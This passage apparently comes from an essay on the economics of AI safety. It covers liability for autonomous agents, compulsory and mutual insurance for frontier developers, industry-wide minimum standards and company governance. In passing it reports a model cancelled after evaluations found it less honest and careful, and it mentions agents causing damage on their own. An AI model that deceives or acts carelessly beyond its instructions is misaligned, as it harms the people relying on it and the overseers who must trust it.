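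It's much less clear who would pay for damage done by an agent acting on its own. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that the Trump administration prefers existing liability law to new safety rules. But courts have few precedents for dividing responsibility between the company that built a model and the customer who told it what to do. A developer that expects to pay for half the damage has about half the legal incentive to prevent it. Separately, a White House task force warned developers in October to disclose incidents immediately. Without a rule like that, heavier penalties could lead companies to look less hard for their own failures.

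### Would compulsory insurance work?

The standard argument for compulsory insurance is that a company can't lose more than it has. If a disaster did $1 trillion of damage, even an AI company with $131 billion in the bank would pay only a fraction of it. Lawyers call such a company "judgment-proof". Under an insurance requirement, the company would pay a yearly premium to cover part of that unlikely loss, and it could lower the premium by being safer.

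Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, doesn't think this is the main reason to require insurance. The largest commercial coverage is at most about $20 billion, which the big technology companies could pay themselves. In 2025, Trout thought a liability of that size might bankrupt Anthropic, but Anthropic has since become rich enough to pay it. Trout considers the race for customers and founders' overconfidence stronger reasons to require insurance. An insurer isn't racing to release a model, and it loses money if it underestimates the risk.

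Several conditions have to hold for this to work:

- The requirement should apply to the few leading developers and cover only catastrophes. Customers and ordinary lawsuits already discourage small, frequent harms to users.
- Coverage should be at least about $2 billion and include attacks on infrastructure and chemical, biological and nuclear harms, which ordinary policies usually exclude.
- Companies shouldn't be able to use a "captive" insurer, a subsidiary that insures only its parent, because it would have no independent interest in checking the parent's safety.
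- The law should make clear who is liable, preferably without requiring proof of negligence.

The more coverage a company buys, the more it can save by becoming safer. Insurers told Trout they might charge 6% to 10% of the amount covered, compared with 0.05% to 0.5% for typical cyber insurance. On $300 million of coverage, a drop from 10% to 6% would save $12 million a year, enough for six researchers at $2 million each. On $2 billion, it would save $80 million a year, but most insurers would probably refuse to cover more than about $500 million.

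Trout proposes that AI companies form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, while the government threatens to make the insurance industry provide coverage if they don't form one. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, a 2026 paper by Dattani, Trout and Rune Kvist, adds that a mutual could set standards, have members review each other's incidents and pay for shared safety research. Each company would have a reason to watch the others, since it would help pay for their accidents.

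Nuclear power is a partial precedent. American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and adjusts each plant's premium based on what it finds. Trout also cites research on oil drilling in which an insurance requirement improved safety. But nuclear plants change slowly and insurers can study decades of experience with them, whereas they have almost no past losses from which to estimate the risk of a new AI model.

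Insurance can also reduce safety. An insured company has less reason to be careful, and insurers that compete for customers may charge too little or help clients avoid liability rather than help them prevent harm. Even a single insurer for the whole industry might prefer low standards if courts judge negligence by what the industry normally does, because raising the standard would make its customers liable more often. This is why Trout wants liability without proof of negligence.

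For now, insurers are increasingly excluding AI from businesses' general and professional liability policies, according to *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026). *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) treats this as an obstacle to AI use that the government should remove. But the exclusions could help safety, because a business that has to pay for its chatbot's mistakes has more reason to choose a reliable AI model, as Tsoy's model of AI suppliers predicts.

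Anthropic warns that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, and nobody could collect a payout after human extinction. Trout hopes that precautions against insurable disasters would also make extinction less likely.

### What would minimum standards do to profits?

A safety rule that binds every company costs each of them much less than taking the same precaution alone. In the earlier example, a company with 20% of the market lost about 15% of its use by falling a month behind rivals that held 70%. If the rule delays those rivals by a month too, the company loses only about 2%, all of it to minor models that the rule doesn't cover. At Anthropic's revenue, the monthly cost falls from about $850 million to somewhat over $100 million. If the rule covers only half of the main rivals, the loss is about 10%, so a national rule that leaves out strong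 foreign companies would give careful companies much less protection.

This helps explain why a company might ask to be regulated. Sellers (2026) writes in *Anthropic slams the brakes on AI development (again). Should we be worried?* that Anthropic delayed training its next model and called for mandatory checks on AI. A company that already runs thorough tests also benefits if the law makes its rivals pay for them, and a fixed cost is hardest on small competitors.

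A shared delay might even raise the industry's profits, since slower competition could let companies spend much less on replacing capability that rivals have made obsolete. Customers would wait longer for better models. All of this rests on Zhang and colleagues' estimates, and no regulator has tried such a rule on frontier AI and measured its effect on profits or safety spending. A badly designed minimum could also fail to make products safer, as theoretical models of AI supply give conflicting results about weak standards.

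### Which rules inside a company work?

Of the remedies companies have adopted themselves, evaluations that can block a launch have the best record, because OpenAI canceled GPT-6.1 Astra after it had become less honest and less careful. That record is short, and customers would have disliked those faults, so OpenAI also had a commercial reason to cancel. An evaluation can block a launch only over the dangers it measures, and the company that wants to launch also sets the passing score.

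Guardrail metrics work well when the company can measure the problem quickly, as Bing could with slow searches. A similar rule could work for harmful replies, but small increases can add up over many releases. If the rule lets each release increase harmful replies by 1%, fifty releases can increase them by 64% without any release breaking it. A company can prevent this by comparing each release with a fixed baseline as well as with the previous version.

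Protected budgets for safety work failed in the one well-documented case, OpenAI's vague promise of 20% of its compute to its Superalignment team. A better promise would specify the number of chips per week and who can take them away, and would require any exceptions to be made public. It might still protect pointless experiments, but at least the safety team wouldn't have to win every argument against a product team.

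Anthropic has gone further than most companies in limiting its shareholders' power. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members must have no financial interest in the company, generally elects a majority of the board. A company set up by the seven founders will have 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, through a special share that pays nothing. Outside investors who wanted faster releases therefore couldn't replace the board.

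This removes one source of pressure, but the founders and employees own ordinary shares, and the company still needs customers and chips. A board's formal authority may also have little effect. When OpenAI's nonprofit board fired Sam Altman in 2023, more than 700 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned, and Altman returned. A board can hold back a profitable model only if it is willing to use its power and the staff accept its decision.

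### What remains unprofitable?

Customers, lawsuits and a company's own reliance on AI already give it reasons to fix bugs, prevent costly mistakes and control the agents it uses every day. Work that protects people from a product they enjoy is harder to fund. If a chatbot makes a lonely person more dependent on it, that person may never complain or cancel, and their family will usually sue only after something terrible has happened. A company can detect such harm with longer experiments, but reducing it may permanently lower revenue.

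Preventing misuse is unprofitable when victims can't trace the harm to a particular model. An AI company that spends $10 million to stop $50 million of fraud loses money if victims and courts would never have traced the fraud to its model. If the criminals move to a rival's model, the company also gets little credit, and society benefits little.

The results of research on controlling future AI are also easy to copy, which weakens each company's incentive to fund it. Suppose a method costs $100 million to develop and would save each of four companies $40 million in expected losses. Together they would save $160 million, but none would pay for it alone. They could share the cost through a mutual insurer or an industry research fund, or governments could pay for it with grants.

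Trout cites a survey in which 70% of machine-learning researchers wanted society to prioritize safety research more. The share stayed about the same when the survey's examples included everyday problems such as biased decisions, but fewer respondents then chose "much more". The survey measures opinion, not spending, but it suggests that researchers see the largest gap in work on catastrophic risk.

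A long release delay when a rival is close behind is probably the most expensive safety measure that doesn't pay for itself. It can cost hundreds of millions of dollars and let the rival take customers, while most of the benefit may go to people who will never know about it. A company has a financial reason to wait only if its rivals must wait too, or if the disaster it fears would cost it more than the delay.
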